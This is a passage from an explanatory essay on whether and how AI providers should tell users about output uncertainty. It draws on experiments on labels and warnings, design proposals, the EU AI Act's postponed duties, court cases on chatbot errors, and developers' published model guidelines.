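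Participants would need to be able to search, add a detail or ask again in response to what they learned. The researchers would measure how often each group accepted right and wrong answers, how accurate its final answers were, and whether people chose an action that suited the cause. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong answers from 55% to 50%, the experiment would need about 1,600 decisions about wrong answers in each group. If each person judged eight wrong answers, that would take 200 people per group, and somewhat more in practice because one person's decisions tend to be alike.

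If true causes did help, the next step would be to replace them with the system's own diagnoses. These might help less, just as hedges in the puzzle experiment worked less well when they depended on the model's own uncertainty. If the diagnosis was missing knowledge but the real problem was an ambiguous question, the user might search the web for an answer to the wrong question.

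## Why should users be told, and who has to tell them?

No experiment has yet shown that people make better decisions when they know why a system is uncertain, so the case for telling them needs other support. It usually rests on four premises:

1. Users decide whether to act on AI outputs, and they bear or cause the consequences.
2. They can't judge how reliable an output is just by reading it.
3. Information about reliability can improve their decisions.
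4. Providers, the companies that develop and sell AI systems, can supply this information.

If all four premises are true, a provider that withholds the information leaves people to take risks they can't see. But each is true of only some systems and users.

### Testing the premises

Ruth uses the chatbot to decide whether to take ibuprofen, and a wrong answer could damage her own kidneys. But often one person uses a system and another bears the consequences. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes an Austrian woman, known in court papers as CK, who was refused a ten-euro-a-month mobile contract because of an automated credit assessment. The mobile operator was the user, and if the assessment was wrong, it lost only one small customer. CK couldn't choose whether to rely on the assessment, but she could challenge it if she knew how it worked. The argument for telling users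 therefore needs a second argument for telling the people whom the outputs affect.

The claim that users can't judge reliability is well supported for factual answers, where readers' estimates of whether a chatbot was right were only slightly better than guesses. The claim is weaker where users can test the output themselves. A programmer can run a chatbot's code, and someone who asked for a birthday poem can judge whether it is good.

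The most doubtful part of the argument is that information improves decisions. In one medical experiment, even randomly placed hedges helped people, while in another, highlighted words made them accept more wrong answers. But people who take a risk also have a claim to know about it, whether or not knowing improves their decisions. If a study found that most patients ignore the side effects listed in a medicine's leaflet, few people would conclude that the manufacturer may keep those effects secret. Some patients do read the list, as do doctors and journalists. This is a reason to make the information available, but not to put a warning on every answer.

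Providers can report how their tests went, whom the tests included and when the training data end. Estimating the chance that a particular answer is wrong is harder and can take a lot of computation. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* proposes requiring developers to build such estimates into their models. It describes a common method, called an ensemble, in which developers train several copies of a model from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. With the typical five copies, training and use both take about five times as much computation.

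The dilemma in the paper's title comes from the European Union's AI Act, which puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training one model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations would stay well below that limit, but training five copies would take 1.5 × 10²⁵ and could trigger the extra duties. A measure that makes a model safer to use could therefore bring more regulation. Methods that sample several answers from one model avoid the extra training but still need more computation for each answer.

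### A market where buyers can't see quality

Providers that can supply the information may not want to. Economists call a bad used car a lemon. In one theory, buyers who can't recognize lemons won't pay more than an average car is worth, so owners of good cars stop selling and the average quality falls.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people behave in a similar market for AI. They had 330 people judge skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, with ten cases of each. People could decide each case themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for each right answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people deciding on their own to be right about 55% of the time.

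Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others saw a label showing accuracy in outside testing. Every good system had a high accuracy label, but so did a third of the bad ones, because they had done well on tests despite poor training data. The table shows how often a randomly chosen system would be right on average.

| Bad systems out of ten | Any system | A system with a high label |
|---|---|---|
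| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% |

With six bad systems, people should use the market only if they can see the labels. With nine, they do better on their own even when they can see the labels.

The labels did not significantly change how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. With three bad systems, people who saw labels got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten than people who didn't. With six, the gain was about 0.8. With nine, it was small enough to be due to chance. People without labels learned little from experience, even though they found out after every case whether the answer was right. They overestimated how common bad systems were when there were few, and underestimated it when there were many.

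This is good evidence that a simple, imperfect label can help people choose between systems. It doesn't show that information about individual answers would help, because people in the experiment chose a system without seeing its answer. The bad systems were also unrealistic, since anyone who knew that a program was right only 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions could reverse its answers and be right 85% of the time. Because the researchers fixed the prices and simulated the sellers, the experiment can't show whether good providers would leave the market.

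Real sellers can choose what to reveal. Erlei and colleagues review research on other products, which found that companies tend to put nutrition labels only on their healthier foods unless the law requires them on the rest. Prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices. Public report cards for health care changed patients' choices, but they also gave providers a reason to avoid patients who might worsen their results. An AI company could similarly improve its results by testing its product on easy cases. A duty to publish accuracy therefore works best if someone outside the company decides what the test must include.

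### Should a system teach its users to distrust it?

Claudio Pinhanez, an AI researcher at IBM, wants to go further than disclosure. His paper *Expose Uncertainty, Instill Distrust, Avoid Explanations* proposes that any display of AI results follow the three guidelines in its title.

To expose uncertainty, a system should give realistic estimates in a form that is easy to understand. In 2021, Pinhanez asked Google in Portuguese for the world's gross domestic product, and it returned a figure for total wealth, $226 trillion. The same question in English returned $84.54 trillion. Google presented both figures as the answer. Pinhanez suggests it could have introduced them with a phrase such as "A related answer to your question may be."

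To instill distrust, a system should encourage users to doubt both its results and its overall abilities, for instance by showing them its mistakes. When IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, it answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. Pinhanez thinks such public errors are healthy because they show people what a system can't do, and most users never see their own systems fail so obviously.

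The guideline against explanations applies only to those that increase users' trust in a result. Pinhanez thinks AI systems imitate people's sense of which things are similar, which people can't explain either. A plausible explanation would therefore make users more confident without telling them when to doubt the result. Developers, auditors and regulators could still receive explanations.

The experiments partly support this, since explanations often made people accept wrong answers more readily. The guideline as written would still allow an uncertainty explanation such as "the photo is blurred", because it gives users a reason to doubt the result. But a ban on anything that increases trust could rule out sources, which helped people whether the AI was right or wrong.

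Deliberately making users distrust a tool is harder to defend, because doubt can cause errors too. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time and its user 80%. If the user distrusts the tool enough to ignore it in a third of cases, chosen more or less at random, accuracy falls to 90% and the number of errors doubles. Pinhanez cites a study in which people who had seen a machine make errors preferred a human, even when they had evidence that the machine did better. He presents this as proof that showing errors is a practical way to create distrust, but it is also proof that the method can lead people to choose the worse adviser.

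The market experiment found a similar loss without any warnings. One group of 30 people also saw the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify a system that was right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Erlei and colleagues estimate that this cost them an average of 147 coins each, or about five of the 27 right answers they could have expected by always delegating. The researchers suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this. A warning that made such people more cautious would have made their results worse.

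### Tools that users steer

Zhang and Hußmann object to the role that most AI systems give people, a more basic problem than the wording of a warning. These systems present a finished output and ask a person to accept or reject it, and Zhang and Hußmann argue that people are bad at this. Decades of research on automation, including work on pilots who monitor an autopilot, have found that people are poor passive supervisors. Companies sometimes have to limit what their automation does so that the supervisor has a chance of keeping up. A clearer display makes supervising more pleasant but still leaves people in a role that doesn't suit them.

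They would rather have developers build tools that users steer while doing the task themselves, and they give several examples:

- A program finds medical images similar to a patient's. Doctors can crop the image to show which region matters, pin good examples, and move sliders to give a clinical feature more or less weight.
- A program fills in damaged parts of a picture. The user paints rough guidance onto the picture, sees the result and paints again.
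- Translation and data-cleaning tools offer suggestions that the user can accept, change or ignore while working.

A partly wrong output from such a tool can still be useful, because the user corrects it and carries on. Users also learn the tool's capabilities by using it, without reading an explanation.

The proposal works best when users can recognize a good result. Someone restoring a photograph can see that a face looks wrong, but Ruth can't tell whether an answer about ibuprofen is wrong, however many sliders she has. A nurse needs a sepsis alert because nobody has noticed the infection yet. Steering may also reinforce what people already believe. A doctor who suspects a particular disease and pins images of it will probably get more of them. So even a well-designed tool should include a warning about what it does badly, for example that it was trained on few images of a certain kind.

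### Do warnings excuse the provider?

Another objection is that disclosure puts the burden on the wrong people. If a warning leads a million users to spend two minutes each checking an answer, together they spend more than 33,000 hours. The provider could have spent a fraction of that time making the system more accurate for everyone. A warning may also protect the provider when something goes wrong, because the provider can say that users knew the risk. Zhang and Hußmann make part of this argument when they complain that current designs require users to compensate for the algorithm's shortcomings.

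The objection is right about general notices that AI can make mistakes, which cost the provider almost nothing and don't help users decide what to check. It is much less persuasive against specific information, because some errors will remain however hard a provider works. Similar cases turn out differently, and the world changes after training. Publishing error rates also puts pressure on providers. The face analysis companies improved their products within months of a public audit. A warning still shouldn't replace the duty to reduce errors, and courts and lawmakers can enforce that duty even when a provider has given one.

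### What European law requires now

One reason for regulation, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether it treated a job applicant unfairly. The Act divides responsibility between the providers of AI systems and the organizations that use them in their work, called deployers. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as programs that sort job applications, score exams or assess credit.

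In July 2026, the EU postponed most of those duties. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Duty | Who gets the information | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI (Article 4) | Staff of providers and deployers | Applies, but the EU weakened it in July 2026 |
| Say that a person is dealing with an AI system, and mark AI-generated content (Article 50) | The public | Applies since August 2, 2026 |
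| Describe a general-purpose model's abilities and limits (Article 53) | Companies that build on the model | Applies since August 2025 |
| Supply instructions that state accuracy, limitations and known risks (Articles 13 and 15) | Deployers | Postponed |
| Design for human oversight, and assign competent people to it (Articles 14 and 26) | The people who oversee the system | Postponed |
| Explain an individual decision (Article 86) | The person affected | Not postponed, but its effect is unclear |

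The postponed duties include much of what the argument for disclosure supports. Instructions for use must include the system's accuracy in testing, what could change that accuracy, and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. People who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

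The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies these rules from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as software for robot-assisted surgery. The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by the time of the update. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes only bought time. The lawyer Kowalski (2026) advises companies to keep preparing.

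The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterward. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply. The amendments also add a disclosure duty. When one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider will generally have to tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, but the EU has postponed this duty along with others.

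The right to an explanation starts on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page, and the amendments did not change that date. But the right covers only decisions that use high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

The EU's data protection law already gives people like CK some protection. According to SmarterArticles, the EU's highest court ruled in her case on February 27, 2025 that whoever is responsible for such a decision must describe the procedure and principles they actually applied, and that handing over the algorithm isn't enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data they used and how. This is useful to someone whose file contains a mistake, but even an accurate description doesn't show how often the procedure produces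 wrong results.

Error rates and explanations serve different purposes. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, point out that when a doctor misdiagnoses a patient, a court asks what she considered and how she reached her conclusion, because even a careful doctor is sometimes wrong. A figure such as 95% accuracy doesn't provide that information, and a badly chosen figure can mislead, since a self-driving car might have fewer accidents than human drivers but more fatal ones. Reed and colleagues want courts to have an account of the individual decision, but a person deciding whether to act on an output needs to know the error rate beforehand.

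None of the EU duties would help Ruth much. The chatbot's provider has to design it so that she knows she is talking to an AI system, but the Act doesn't require anyone to tell her how reliable the system is. Even when the postponed rules start, the instructions for use will go to deployers such as the pharmacy, and only if the chatbot counts as high-risk.

### When lawyers and airlines pass on false answers

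Outside Europe, courts have applied older rules to decide who should have checked an AI output. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* mentions two well-known cases that put the burden on different people.

In the United States, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on. The judge who fined the lawyers over invented cases in 2023 did not accept their trust in the chatbot as a defense. The judge wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file. In 2024, the American Bar Association advised lawyers that they need a reasonable understanding of a tool's limits, and that how much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task.

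In the Air Canada chatbot case, the airline argued that the customer could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. The Canadian tribunal did not expect him to check. It said he had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not, and it ordered the airline to compensate him.

Both decisions put the duty to check on the party that could have found the error most easily. Lawyers have the training and the databases to look up a case, and their clients pay them to do it. The airline knew its own fares, and its customer had good reason to believe what it told him. By that standard, Ruth's pharmacy should check its chatbot's answers about medicines before it expects her to.

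### Rules that developers set for their models

A chatbot can also tell users about its doubts in conversation, and two leading developers have published documents that ask their models to do so. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells models to express uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. It also asks them to explain the source of their uncertainty. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to be calibrated, and to be open about its confidence without sounding more or less sure than it is. It also treats needless caveats as a fault, because an overcautious answer has drawbacks for the person who wanted help.

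These rules are close to what the experiments support, but they are aims rather than guarantees. A model can express only the doubts that it can detect. Tests have found that models overstate their confidence on hard questions and often answer ambiguous questions without detecting the ambiguity, so a model could follow its instructions and still mislead people. The documents also don't give users legal rights. If Ruth's chatbot sounds certain and is wrong, she can't demand that the developer follow its own rules, and she probably doesn't know that they exist.
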